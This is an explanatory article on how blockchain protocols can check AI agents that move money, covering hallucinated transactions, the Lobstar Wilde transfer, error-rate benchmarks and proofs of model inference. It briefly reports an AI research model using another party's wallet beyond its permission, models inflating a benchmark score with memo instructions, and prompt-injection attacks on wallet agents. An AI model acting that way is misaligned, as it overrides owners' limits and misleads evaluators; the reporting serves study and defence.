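# How blockchain protocols can check or limit what AI agents do

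## How a model's output becomes a blockchain transaction

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, such as a search engine, a code editor or a company's customer records. If the tools include a crypto wallet, the text that the model writes can move money on a blockchain, usually with no way to get it back. Language models sometimes produce false statements. When an agent acts on a false statement from its own model, such as a wrong amount, address, balance or rule, the result is a *hallucinated action*. Every blockchain already has checks for rejecting bad transactions, and engineers have begun to extend them to the model's side of the process. How far they can be extended depends on what they already check.

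### What the nodes of a blockchain check

A blockchain is a record of accounts and balances. Many computers, called nodes, each keep a copy of it, and no copy is the master. The copies stay identical because every node applies the same transactions in the same order under the same rules. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI agents and blockchains interact, describes this as a deterministic state machine, in which a function δ takes the current state *s* and a transaction *t* and gives the next state, *s′* = δ(*s*, *t*), or gives nothing if *t* is invalid in *s*. The same *s* and *t* must always give the same *s′* on every machine.

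Ethereum, the chain that most of the research on agents deals with, has two kinds of account. A private key, a long secret number, controls an ordinary account. Whoever has the key can sign transactions with it, and anyone can verify the signature without learning the key. A wallet is the software or device that manages keys and produces signatures. The other kind of account belongs to a smart contract, a program on the chain that can hold money and pay it out under its own rules. A contract runs only when a transaction calls it.

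The sender of a transaction pays for the computation it uses, which is measured in units of gas. *Transactions*, a page of Ethereum's public documentation, gives the simplest case, a transfer of 1 ETH (ether, the chain's own currency), which takes 21,000 units of gas. If each unit costs 200 gwei (billionths of an ETH), the fee is 4,200,000 gwei, or 0.0042 ETH.

Validators are the nodes that propose new blocks of transactions and vote on them. Each one deposits 32 ETH as stake, and the protocol can destroy some or all of it if the validator misbehaves, a penalty called slashing. According to *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, another page of the same documentation, a validator that offends alone loses about 1% of its stake, while validators that offend en masse can lose all of it. Validators can be slashed only for proposing two blocks for the same time slot or for signing contradictory votes. Both offences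 leave signed messages that any node can compare. The protocol does not slash validators for being wrong about the outside world, and nodes would have nothing to check such errors against.

A transaction has finality when nobody can realistically remove it from the record. Ethereum divides time into slots of 12 seconds and epochs of 32 slots, and a block becomes final once validators with two-thirds of all stake have backed the checkpoints that cover it. Chainstack, a company that runs nodes for customers, puts the wait at about two epochs, or roughly 13 minutes. To undo a final block, an attacker would have to forfeit at least a third of all staked ETH. Ethereum's *Frequently Asked Questions* on staking notes that blocks never become final on proof-of-work chains, where miners compete by computation. A block there only becomes less and less likely to disappear, and users decide when to trust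 it. By contrast, Arc's *Transaction Lifecycle* describes a chain on which a transaction is either pending or final.

### The oracle problem

Contract code can read only what is already on the chain. Chainlink's *Smart Contracts and External Data* explains that if a contract called a website for a price, nodes making the call a moment apart might receive different prices, and their copies of the record would stop matching. (Chainlink sells data services to contracts, but the argument does not depend on that.) Outside data therefore has to come in through an oracle, a service that puts the data into a transaction so that every node reads the same number.

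Even when every node receives the same number, that number may be wrong. *Oracles*, in the Ethereum documentation, gives the example of Alice, who bets 20 ETH on the next US president in a market run by a contract. The contract needs an oracle to report the winner from outside the blockchain. If the oracle reports the loser as the winner, every node will process the report identically and the contract will pay the wrong people. This is called the oracle problem. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025) describes it as a fundamental limit, because blockchains secure agreement about their own internal state but cannot verify what comes from outside.

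### Why a model's answer is outside data too

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, go through the arithmetic with a toy customer-service agent. The model gives each possible next token a score *z*, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

*T* is the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution. Their example has four tokens, each of which starts a different action, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At *T* = 1 the probabilities are 0.637 for looking up the order, 0.202 for escalating the case, 0.142 for asking a question and 0.019 for denying the request. The software then draws one token at random with these probabilities, so about one run in fifty will deny the request, while most will look up the order. The chosen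 token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a small early difference can change the rest of the run. Because the agent's software parses the finished text into an action, that difference may lead to a different tool call.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token, only partly removes the variation in a model's output. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that results can vary even at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, and attributes this to rounding errors and to low-level routines on the chip that do not always behave the same way. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives a somewhat different explanation. Computers store fractions with limited precision, so the order of addition matters: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. When the lab repeated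 one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics chip, the results were identical to the last bit, which contradicts the usual explanation that the chip's many parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. The results changed when the lab computed the same row of numbers alone and then as part of a larger batch. A commercial server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the batch size depends on traffic, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

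The laboratory's remedy is to rewrite the routines so that batch size no longer affects the order of addition, so the variation is an engineering problem and probably not permanent. For now, though, thousands of nodes cannot each send the same prompt to a hosted model and count on getting the same text. Running the model on Ethereum itself would also be too expensive, because every validator repeats every computation and the sender pays for it in gas. The model therefore has to run elsewhere, and its answer reaches the chain as outside data, much as an election result does. That would still be true if the variation were removed, and the answer could still be wrong, since a perfectly reproducible model can give the same wrong address every time.

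### One payment, step by step

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, divides an agent's path to the chain into six stages: observing, reasoning, planning, authorizing, executing and verifying. For example, the owner of a small firm might tell an agent to pay a supplier, Ash, 80 dollars in a digital dollar token for this month's invoice.

1. **The request.** The agent collects the owner's message, the invoice, the address book and the account's balance. The owner can check the wording of the request, and the agent's software can check the balance against a node. The invoice is riskier, because a stranger may have written false figures or hidden instructions into it.

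2. **The model's text.** The model reads all this and writes what to do next. Whoever runs the model can keep a log of input and output. An outsider who wants to know whether that model really produced that text needs special evidence or a second run.

3. **The tool call.** The agent's software parses the text into a function name with parameters, here a transfer with a recipient, an amount and a token. The developer can have ordinary code test the form of the call, and can also have it compare the recipient with the address book.

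4. **The unsigned transaction.** A software library fills in the sender, the destination, a running number, the fee limits and a data field. In a token payment the destination is the token's contract, and the payee appears only inside the data. *Transactions* decodes a real example: four bytes select the function "transfer", the next 32 hold the payee's address, and the last 32 hold the amount, 990,206,452. That integer carries no unit. If the token counts in millionths, as some dollar tokens do, it means about 990 dollars; if the token has eighteen decimal places, it is less than a billionth of one token. At this step the wallet can simulate the transaction and show a person a plain-language summary, and the person, or a set of fixed rules, can refuse. Without such a summary people approve bytes they cannot read, a weakness that developers call blind signing.

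5. **The signature.** The wallet signs with the private key. From here on anyone can verify that the holder of the key approved exactly these bytes. Nobody can tell from the signature whether the owner wanted this payment. If a contract controls the account, its code can apply limits of its own.

6. **Inclusion in a block.** A node confirms that the signature is valid and that the sender has enough ETH, then passes the transaction on. A validator puts it into a block, and the other validators execute it again to confirm the new balances. If the contract's code hits an error, such as a transfer larger than the balance, it cancels all the changes. A payment of 80 dollars to the wrong company raises no error.

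7. **Finality.** Some 13 minutes later the record is settled. The agent or the owner can now compare the balances with what they had in mind.

The network runs its own checks at step 6, but the transaction doesn't include the owner's request. Any comparison of the payment with the request therefore has to happen earlier, unless someone translates the request into rules that a contract can apply.

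### Why mistakes cost more here

Algithami compares a blockchain interface with an ordinary web interface, such as a weather service. A wrong answer from the weather service does little harm, and the program can ask again. A wrong transaction is a permanent loss, and Algithami cites billions of dollars lost irreversibly through faulty contracts and execution errors. A web service also typically issues a key with a narrow scope that it can later revoke, while anyone who holds a blockchain key controls the account. Transactions waiting for inclusion are usually visible to everyone, and traders run programs that look for careless orders to exploit, for example by buying just before a large order and selling just after it.

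The comparison with the weather service, which moves no money, exaggerates the difference. A bank's payment interface is a fairer comparison, since banks also move money on instructions from software, and mistakes there also do harm. But a bank can often stop or return a payment and has staff customers can call, neither of which a blockchain offers by default.

### Agents with accounts, and contracts that consult models

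In the payment to Ash, an agent sends transactions from its own account. The money at risk belongs to whoever funded the account, and a limit on the account caps how much they can lose.

A contract can also take a model's answer as input and act on it. For example, Alice's betting market could ask a model who won the election. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* mentions Oraichain, a project that connects AI services to contracts, and Xia and colleagues list several proposed Ethereum standards for such connections. One of them, ERC-7992, covers registering models and verifying proofs about their output. Another, ERC-8033, has a council of agents answer instead of a single agent. The money at stake in these contracts belongs to everyone who uses them. Spending limits also help less, because "candidate A won" and "candidate B won" are equally valid inputs, equally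 small and cheap to send, and the contract will pay out on either.

### Faithful, correct, admissible

Three properties are easy to run together in both settings, partly because the literature uses the word "correct" for more than one of them.

*Faithful inference* means that the output is the one the named model produces on the named input with the named settings. If the software samples at random, the settings must include the random seed, because otherwise one input has many faithful outputs. Xia and colleagues require that a verification method accept a transaction only if the model's output equals the claimed output. They call such an output correct, but their formula covers only where the output came from.

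A *correct output* is a true statement, or an action that does what the person in charge asked for. The closest equivalent in the paper's model is a list of conditions drawn from the person's request, all of which must hold in the final state of the chain. The paper acknowledges that its model takes this list as given, and that a language model translating a request into conditions may produce ambiguous or contradictory ones.

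An *admissible transaction* satisfies rules fixed in advance, whatever the model's reasons for it. In their notation, δ(*s*, *t*) returns nothing if the policy denies *t*. They class admissibility as the only one of the three properties that a protocol could in principle enforce outright. The guarantee of faithfulness is as strong as its proof method, and they hold that protocol logic alone cannot ensure that a transaction fulfils the request.

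The payment to Ash can show how all three differ. Suppose Ash has just changed its address. The invoice gives the new one, but the account's rules still allow payments only to Ash's old address and to another supplier, Birch, with a limit of 100 dollars per payment. Suppose also that the named model misplaces a decimal point when run on this invoice and writes 800. The operator may pass on that output, or may have secretly used a cheaper model instead.

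| Output that reaches the wallet | Faithful | Correct | Admissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named model: 800 dollars to Ash's new address | yes | no | no |
| Cheaper model: 80 dollars to Ash's new address | no | yes | no |
| Cheaper model: 80 dollars to Birch | no | no | yes |

In a variation of this example, the operator is honest and the named model gets the amount right but takes Birch's address from the address book. Birch would receive Ash's 80 dollars even though the output is faithful and the transaction is admissible. A perfect proof of inference would confirm the output, and a perfectly enforced spending limit would allow the transaction.

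## Hallucinated actions and how often they occur

The agent that paid Birch in place of Ash had the right amount and an accurate address book, and it still acted on something false. An action is hallucinated if all of the following hold:

- The action depends on a claim about the world, the request or the rules.
- The claim is false when the agent acts.
- The model produced the claim itself, for instance by guessing or misreading, and did not copy it from an input that was already false.
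- The agent would have acted differently on the true claim.

"Belief" here is shorthand for what the model's text states or what the action presupposes. If Ash's invoice asks for 800 dollars by mistake and the agent pays it, the agent has acted on someone else's error. If the agent gets the date wrong in its notes but pays the right sum to the right company, it has made a false statement but not taken a hallucinated action.

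The more an owner specifies, the easier it is to recognise a hallucinated action afterwards. *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) sorts blockchain agents by the input they take. Conversational agents answer questions and typically only read data, so their errors don't affect the blockchain unless a person acts on them. Instruction-following agents turn a command such as "Swap 1 ETH for USDC" (a dollar token) into a transaction, which an auditor can compare with the command. Goal-directed agents receive an objective, such as higher returns, and choose the transactions themselves. The intended amount of a transaction may then be recorded only in the text generated by the agent's model.

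### Kinds of false claim

| False claim | Example | What the transaction shows | Record needed to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantity or unit | 800 dollars for an 80-dollar invoice | The amount | The request, and the token's number of decimal places |
| Wrong address or contract | Birch's address for Ash's | The destination, or the payee inside the data field | The address book |
| False balance or history | Paying an invoice that the agent paid last week | An ordinary payment, perhaps a repeat of an earlier one or the whole balance | The account's past transactions |
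| Invented rule or data | A 5% late fee that no document mentions, so 84 dollars | The amount, without the reason for it | The document that should contain the rule |

The largest unit errors are often the least harmful. An agent that treats a token with six decimal places as one with eighteen requests a trillion times too much, so the transfer fails because the amount exceeds the balance. The opposite mistake sends the payee almost nothing. Smaller errors, such as a misplaced decimal point, are often more harmful because the amount usually stays below the balance and the transfer goes through.

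An invented rule is harder to detect. A payment of 84 dollars to Ash goes to the right company for nearly the right amount. Nothing on the chain or in the address book contradicts it, so someone has to reread the invoice to find the error.

The same field, such as the amount, can also be wrong for different reasons. An agent may send too much because it misread the request or because it was mistaken about what it already owned. The kind of hallucination depends on which claim was false, since a check would have to catch that claim.

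### Losses with other causes

Reports of AI agents losing money mix hallucinated actions with losses that have other causes and need other protection.

In manipulation, the false claim or harmful instruction comes from an outsider who wants the agent to act on it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) cites Freysa, a bot that a user persuaded to hand over a $47,000 prize pool in November 2024. Newer models resist much of this manipulation. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) planted hostile instructions in wallet tasks, and the agent itself stopped most of them, but some got past it.

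If an intruder takes over an agent's controls, the agent can lose money even if its model never makes a mistake. The agent aixbt, which comments on crypto markets, lost funds this way in 2025, after someone compromised the dashboard its operators used to run it.

Faulty code is a separate problem because it can cause a loss when no model is running. Moonwell, a lending protocol, lost $1.78 million through a misconfigured oracle. Xia and colleagues note that a pull request (a proposed change to the code) associated with the affected component listed an AI tool as co-author. This shows that a developer used the tool somewhere in the change, but not that the tool produced the faulty setting. Moonwell's own post-mortem did not attribute the loss to AI-written code.

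An agent can also exceed its permission even when it has its facts right. In June 2026, an OpenAI research model considered whether it was allowed to use someone else's test-network wallet and then used it, according to Grigera Naón's *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (2026).

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

The best-documented hallucinated action with real money took place on 22 February 2026 on Solana, a blockchain whose own currency is SOL. The agent, Lobstar Wilde, had its own account on X and a wallet that its developer, Nik Pash, had funded with $50,000. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* recounts that Pash had told it to make no mistakes. Pash, who writes as pashpashpash, explained in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* what went wrong:

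1. Strangers had created a token named after the agent, LOBSTAR, and given the agent's wallet 5% of the supply. The agent had formed a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged in its replies.

2. The agent's session then crashed. One tool call had a name longer than the 200 characters that the model's provider allowed, and the provider rejected every request that contained the old conversation. The agent software, OpenClaw, normally has the model write important facts to disk before it shortens a long conversation. That routine starts when the conversation nears its maximum length, so the crash never triggered it.

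3. Pash started a new session. The files on disk survived, including the agent's personality and notes. The conversation was gone from the model's input, and only the conversation contained the fact that the wallet already held 5% of all LOBSTAR.

4. He told the agent to read its old transcripts. From these it reconstructed the habit of buying tokens and giving them away, but not the state of the wallet.

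5. A user asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 worth of LOBSTAR and only then looked at its balance. It saw 52 million tokens, took all of them for the new purchase, and sent everything.

The balance was accurate, but the tokens had not all come from the purchase, as claimed. The error was about where the tokens came from. The user's story, which may have been a lie, explains only why the agent wanted to give away $320.

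The loss would not have happened without the crash, which left the model missing a fact. But the new session still had enough information to notice a problem, because $300 bought tens of thousands of tokens at that day's prices, and the balance was more than a thousand times that. Pash himself points out that checking the balance before the purchase would also have exposed the error.

According to other accounts, the agent meant to send about 52,439 tokens but misplaced the decimal point by three digits. DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* puts the number sent at 52.439 million. The supposed intended amount has exactly the same digits, so somebody may have worked it out backwards from the transfer. A decimal error would have matched the wallet's entire holding only by coincidence, whereas a misread balance would always produce that amount. Pash's explanation,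 which mentions no decimal error, therefore fits better, though his account is the main evidence for the assumptions the model acted on.

It was an ordinary transaction, with a valid signature, a real recipient and an amount the wallet held. A cap on the value of a single gift would have stopped it.

### What the tokens were worth

Pash put the loss at roughly $450,000, SolanaFloor at about $441,000 and DEXTools at around $250,000. These are paper values, calculated by multiplying the number of tokens by a recent price, and the price was moving fast. The $441,000 figure implies a price of about 0.8 cents per token, and the $250,000 figure about 0.5 cents. SolanaFloor valued the same tokens at almost $550,000 when the price rose after the incident.

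The recipient sold them all within about fifteen minutes and reportedly received around $40,000. A common kind of exchange contract shows how a gap like this arises. It holds a pool of *x* tokens and *y* dollars and sets prices so that the product *x* · *y* stays constant. The quoted price is *y*/*x*, so Δ tokens have a paper value of Δ · *y*/*x*. Someone who sells them to the pool, leaving fees aside, receives

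*y* · Δ / (*x* + Δ)

which is the paper value multiplied by *x*/(*x* + Δ). A small sale gets nearly the full price. A sale of ten times as many tokens as the pool holds gets one eleventh of it, or 9%, and $40,000 is about 9% of $441,000. The actual sale may have run through several pools with other traders active, so this is only a rough indication of how thin the market was.

Pash could not have sold the tokens for $441,000 either, and the agent had paid for only the last $300 worth. The $441,000 figure measures the size of the mistake at market price, but $40,000 is a better estimate of what anyone could have sold the tokens for at that moment.

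### Error rates in tests

Testers can count mistakes because they know what each request meant. An early test, OpenBlock Labs' *Text-To-Transaction*, used only 50 requests for common operations such as transfers. Models of 2025 such as o3 and Claude 4 got about 30% of the transactions fully right. Most failures were errors in encoding the data field, which agent developers can leave to an ordinary software library. The Solana Foundation's *Introducing Solana Bench* (2025) presented a test for the Solana chain, after question-and-answer tests had proved too costly to maintain and tests of tool calls too brittle. According to Colosseum, some of its first results had to be filtered because models had raised their scores with "memo instructions" instead of useful operations.

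Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EVM-QuestBench*, ran a much larger test on a private copy of BNB Smart Chain, which executes the same kind of contracts as Ethereum and has a currency called BNB. Of its 107 tasks, 62 ask for a single action, such as a transfer, and 45 for a workflow of two to six steps, such as swapping tokens and then depositing them. For each run the test software picks a wording and fills in random numbers. The model writes code that returns an unsigned transaction. The software signs it with a key that the model never sees, executes it, and compares the resulting state of the chain with what the request called for. A transfer has to match within 0.1%. Twenty models went through all the tasks five times, which makes 10,700 runs. A task counts as passed only if every check succeeds, and some of the averages were:

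| Model | Single actions passed, of 62 | Workflows passed, of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0 | 41.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.6 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5 | 31.6 | 38.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.8 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.6 | 0.0 |

The strongest models passed more than 80% of the workflows but fewer than 60% of the single actions, even though workflows seem harder. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to precision and planning being separate skills. The test design probably explains part of it. A model gets one attempt at a single action and never sees the result, while in a workflow it can look up balances, see what each step did, and try again. If so, an agent that reads the chain between steps may do better than the single-action figures suggest. But Claude Haiku 4.5 did better on single actions than on workflows, so feedback can't fully explain the results.

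The paper also sorts all 10,700 runs by outcome. In 65.5% the model scored points and its numbers matched exactly. In 18.0% the code failed to run or had the wrong form, in 4.6% the chain cancelled the transaction, and 11.1% were other failures. The remaining 0.7% had tiny rounding differences. The success rate is lower than 65.5%. The pass counts of all twenty models add up to about 4,380 runs, or 41%, so roughly a quarter of all runs earned points without meeting every requirement of the task.

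Broken code and cancelled transactions would cost an owner some gas at most. Hallucinated actions correspond to runs in which a valid transaction does the wrong thing. The paper doesn't count these runs separately, but it describes some. Asked to transfer 15% of a BNB balance, weaker models sent 15 BNB. The test accounts start with 100 BNB, so the two amounts are nearly the same, but from an account with 20 BNB the agent would have sent 15 instead of 3. In another case, the model correctly swapped tokens and added them to a pool, then failed at the last step because it had the wrong address for the staking contract. Yang and colleagues report that unfinished workflows like this make up most of the workflow failures of mid-ranking models. On a live chain, the first two transactions would stand, leaving the owner with assets that were meant only as an intermediate step.

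### Valid transactions with the wrong effect

Nearly all the EVM-QuestBench requests are precise, but real requests often are not. *Intent2Tx* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) worked backwards from real Ethereum transactions made between March 2025 and January 2026. For each transaction, a language model wrote a request that might have led to it, stating the goal but not the technical steps. This produced 29,921 requests that need one transaction and 1,575 that need several. Sixteen models then had to turn requests back into transactions using an address book.

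Part of the grading compares the answer with the original, field by field, and this can flatter a dangerous answer. The final score is

*S* = 0.1 · format + 0.3 · logic + 0.2 · parameters + 0.4 · pass

The logic score covers the contract and the function. Each parameter gets 0.4 for being present, 0.3 for the right type and 0.3 for the right value, and the pass score is 1 only if all parameters are right. If the model pays Ash $800 when the original transaction paid $80, format and logic both score 1. The payee and the attached ETH value score 1 each and the amount scores 0.7, so the parameter average is 0.9. The pass score is 0 because the amount is wrong. The weighted total is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.18 + 0 = 0.58, which is more than half the maximum despite a tenfold overpayment. The pass score is therefore the most useful one for someone about to give a model a wallet.

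Exact comparison can also be too strict, since different transactions may achieve the same goal. Pan and colleagues also ran both versions on a copy of Ethereum, set to the block before the original transaction, and checked whether balances changed by the same amounts within 1%. Well-formed transactions often failed this test. Models did better when the prompt included similar solved examples, but they remained weak on requests with several steps. A model wrote the requests after the original transactions took place, and if a request leaves out a detail, the test may reject reasonable answers because it accepts only one.

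A transaction can also follow the request exactly and still cost the owner a lot of money. *DeFiFlowBench* (Kumar, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 mini, confuse protection against slippage with protection against price impact when given trading requests of this sort. Suppose a pool holds 100 ETH and 200,000 dollar tokens, so the quoted price is 2,000 dollars. By the formula above, someone who sells 10 ETH gets about 18,180 dollars. That is 9% less than 10 ETH would bring at the quoted price, because the order itself pushes the price down, a loss called price impact. A slippage limit of 1% cancels the trade if it would bring in less than 99% of the expected 18,180 dollars, or about 18,000. It protects against price changes between quote and execution, but not against the 9% loss, which the expected 18,180 dollars already includes.

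Kumar and colleagues counted a trade as unsafe if its price impact exceeded 5%. On 75 requests reserved for the final test, each model made between 14 and 19 unsafe trades under each of three ordinary prompting methods. With plain prompts, or prompts that listed general constraints, unsafe trades made up 33% to 37% of cases with a definite outcome, including refusals. An explicit instruction to be safe eliminated the unsafe trades, but then only 33% of Gemini's workflows and 7% of GPT's had all the required settings and protections. Ordinary code that added a price-impact check to the models' drafts also eliminated them. Kumar and colleagues warn that this is no guarantee, because the code did not change any limit the model had already set, however loose.

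These percentages depend on how large the requested trades were compared with the test pool, and the team chose both. The number of trades that were hallucinated actions is also debatable. The model acted on an invented rule if it treated a slippage limit as protection against price impact, but it followed instructions if the owner wanted the large trade and would have accepted the cost. The test records that the protection was missing, but not which of these happened.

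All these figures come from small models or from models that newer ones have replaced, so they are better evidence of which mistakes to expect than of how often a current model makes them.

### No rate for deployed agents

No published figure gives the share of deployed agents' transactions that are hallucinated. Calculating it would require counting both the mistakes and all the transactions agents send, and blockchain data isn't enough to make either count. A signature looks the same whether a person, a fixed program or a language model chose the transaction, and the requests that would reveal a mistake stay on private servers.

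*The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) classified problem reports from agent software projects and found 22 failures related to running a blockchain, 5.8% of the total. That is a share of reports, not of agents' actions, and a developer is more likely to report a crash than a payment that went to the wrong company. The count also depends on how the reports were labelled. Two language models labelled them first. One found 19 such failures, while the other found 113 because it included ordinary software errors. Their agreement was 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A third model was used to resolve the disagreements, which produced the count of 22.

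The remaining evidence comes from cases that became public, which tend to be unusual. Lobstar Wilde made its mistake in front of thousands of followers and joked about it afterwards. The attention was profitable. SolanaFloor reports that the LOBSTAR token reached a market value of roughly $13 million within a day, with about $42 million in trades, and that fees helped lift the agent's wallet above $300,000. Some traders suspected a publicity stunt. Nothing public proves that, but anyone who owns a token named after an agent has a reason to spread such a story. A firm whose agent pays the wrong supplier $80 may not notice, and has good reason to keep quiet if it does. Small errors in private accounts are therefore probably much more common than the known cases suggest, and the typical loss is probably much smaller.

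An operator with full logs could estimate its own agent's error rate, but would need many payments to do so. If the true rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* payments is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. At 95% confidence, 300 payments without an error therefore rule out only rates above 1%, and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000. Errors that share a cause, such as a lost session, are not independent, so the operator would need even more payments. The operator would also have to restart the count after changing the model.

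## Proofs and attestations that a given model produced an output

If the company that hosts a model quietly replaces it with a cheaper one, an error rate measured over 3,000 of the original model's payments no longer applies, though the replies may look the same. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, lists what a customer cannot tell from a hosted model's reply: which model wrote it, whether the host compressed the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) more than advertised, whether it cut the answer short, and whether it chose the random tokens as promised. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, participants gave a lot of attention to proving which version of a model is running, because an outside evaluation may not hold for a modified version.

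Evidence that a given model produced an output can be a mathematical proof, a statement signed by a chip, or a certified record of an internet connection. These differ greatly in the resources they require and in whom the customer has to trust. All three check whether the model produced the output, so a false answer can still pass.

### What an accepted proof establishes

The host first publishes a commitment *C*, a short fingerprint of the weights *W*. It cannot find other weights with the same fingerprint. Later the model receives an input *x* and a random seed *r*, and the host returns an output *y* together with a proof π. The proof system has *verification soundness* if

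Verify(*C*, *x*, *r*, *y*, π) = accept implies *y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*)

except with negligible probability. *F* is the exact procedure for running the model, including every rounding step and the rule for when to stop. In Solberg's system, a cheat who computes *Q* hashes in search of a forged proof succeeds with probability at most *Q* · 2⁻¹⁰³, under standard assumptions. For 2⁸⁰ hashes, about a trillion trillion, that is one in eight million.

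A host that runs a cheaper model therefore cannot produce a valid proof for its reply unless the named model would have written the same reply. Changing 80 dollars to 800 on the way to the wallet would also invalidate the proof. Cutting a reply short can be just as harmful. For example, ending "Pay Ash 80 dollars once the owner approves" after "dollars" removes the condition that the owner must approve. Solberg includes the stopping rule in the proved statement because otherwise the beginning of any valid reply would also count as valid.

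The seed also needs protection from the host. The toy customer-service agent described earlier denied a request with probability 0.019. A host free to choose the seed would need about 53 attempts on average to get a denial, and that denial would be a faithful output. Solberg derives the seed partly from a number that the customer picks. The host could still refuse to answer until the customer picks a number that produces the output the host wants, so customers should count refusals.

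A proof that a model produced an output stops a person from typing a reply and passing it off as the model's. But someone who controls the input can get nearly the same result by telling the model to repeat a given sentence, and the proof would still be valid. To detect this, the verifier has to see the whole input, including any instructions the host puts in front of it. Solberg's verifier rejects any proof where the beginning of the input is hidden.

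### From a valid proof to a safe payment

Xia and colleagues, in their survey of agents and blockchains, describe verifiable computation as a way to prove that an agent's "reasoning and actions are correct". Getting from a valid proof to the payment the owner wanted takes five premises:

1. The output is the one the committed model gives on the committed input.
2. The committed weights belong to the model the owner chose.
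3. The input is true and contains everything the model needs.
4. On such an input, the model's output is correct.
5. The wallet sends the transaction that the output describes.

A proof of inference establishes only where the output came from. A commitment binds particular weights, not a marketing name, as Lim and Yong (2026) observe in *Seal, Then Sample*, so checking that the weights belong to the right model requires a trustworthy register of fingerprints. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the fingerprint. The truth of the input depends on whoever supplied it. A contract can check that a transaction matches the output by rebuilding the transaction from the output and comparing the two.

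A proof that a committed model produced an output does not show that the output is correct. Suppose the contract behind Alice's betting market asks a committed model who won the election, and the model outputs the loser's name. The proof still verifies, because the model did produce that output, and the contract pays the wrong people. If the model is wrong on such questions at rate *e*, and a forged proof succeeds with probability ε, an accepted answer is wrong with probability at most about *e* + ε. With *e* at one in a thousand and ε at one in eight million, nearly all the risk comes from the model's errors, which a stronger proof would not reduce.

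The proof is still useful here because, without it, *e* is the error rate of whatever the host is running. The proof lets us apply test results for the named model to the model that answers, as long as the real questions resemble the test questions.

### How a cryptographic proof of inference works

The host first commits to the model's weights. It expands them with an error-correcting code, which spreads any change over many places, and cuts the result into pieces. It computes a hash of each piece, a short number that changes unpredictably if the data changes. Then it hashes the hashes together in a tree until only a few are left, which form the fingerprint.

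Next, the host needs a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because proof systems calculate modulo a prime *p*, keeping only the remainder after division by *p*. Solberg restricts the weights to whole numbers from −127 to 127 and fixes a rule for every rounding. Since only remainders count, a dishonest host could pass off 120 as 19 if *p* were 101. Sable's prime is about 2³¹, and a sum of 2¹⁵ products of such weights and inputs can reach 2²⁹, so the proof has to include bounds that keep every number in range.

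Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and the *sumcheck* method lets a verifier check a product without repeating the multiplication. Suppose matrix *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), matrix *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the host claims that their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

The verifier picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and uses them to blend the claimed product into a single number. Blending two values *u* and *v* with a number *r* means computing (1 − *r*) · *u* + *r* · *v*. Blending the rows of the claimed product with *r* = 2 gives (67, 78), and blending those two entries with *r* = 3 gives −2 · 67 + 3 · 78 = 100. The verifier also blends the rows of *A* with *r* = 2, which gives (5, 6), and the columns of *B* with *r* = 3, which gives (8, 10). If the product is right, 5 · 8 + 6 · 10 must equal 100, and it does.

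In a real model this sum has thousands of terms, and the verifier wants to avoid adding them up. The host therefore draws a straight line through each pair of numbers. The line *a*(*t*) = 5 + *t* passes through 5 at *t* = 0 and 6 at *t* = 1, and *b*(*t*) = 8 + 2*t* passes through 8 and 10. The host multiplies them and sends the result:

*g*(*t*) = (5 + *t*)(8 + 2*t*) = 40 + 18*t* + 2*t*²

The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 40 + 60 = 100. It then picks another random number, say *t* = 4, and calculates *g*(4) = 144. To confirm this, it needs one value from each line, *a*(4) = 9 and *b*(4) = 16, whose product is also 144.

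Now suppose the host claims 44 where the product has 43. The blended claim becomes 96, but the true sum is 100. To pass the first check, the host has to send a false polynomial, such as 38 + 18*t* + 2*t*², which passes because 38 + 58 = 96. At *t* = 4 this polynomial gives 142, but *a*(4) · *b*(4) is 144, so the verifier rejects. The host had to send its polynomial before it knew *t*, and two different quadratics agree at two points at most.

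The method saves no work on a two-by-two example. For a sum of 2ⁿ terms it takes *n* rounds, each of which halves the number of terms, so 8,192 terms take thirteen rounds. A false claim passes the check with probability at most *nd*/*N*, where *d* is the degree of the polynomials and *N* is the number of values the verifier can draw from. In Sable, *N* is about 2¹²⁴, so the bound for thirteen rounds with quadratic polynomials is about 26/2¹²⁴.

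Models also contain functions such as exponentials, which are awkward to express as sums and products. For these the host and the verifier agree in advance on a table of permitted pairs of input and output, and the host proves that every pair it used is in the table. A method called LogUp turns each pair into a single number and compares two sums at a random point *Z*:

Σᵢ 1/(*Z* − *a*ᵢ) = Σᵥ *m*(*v*)/(*Z* − *v*)

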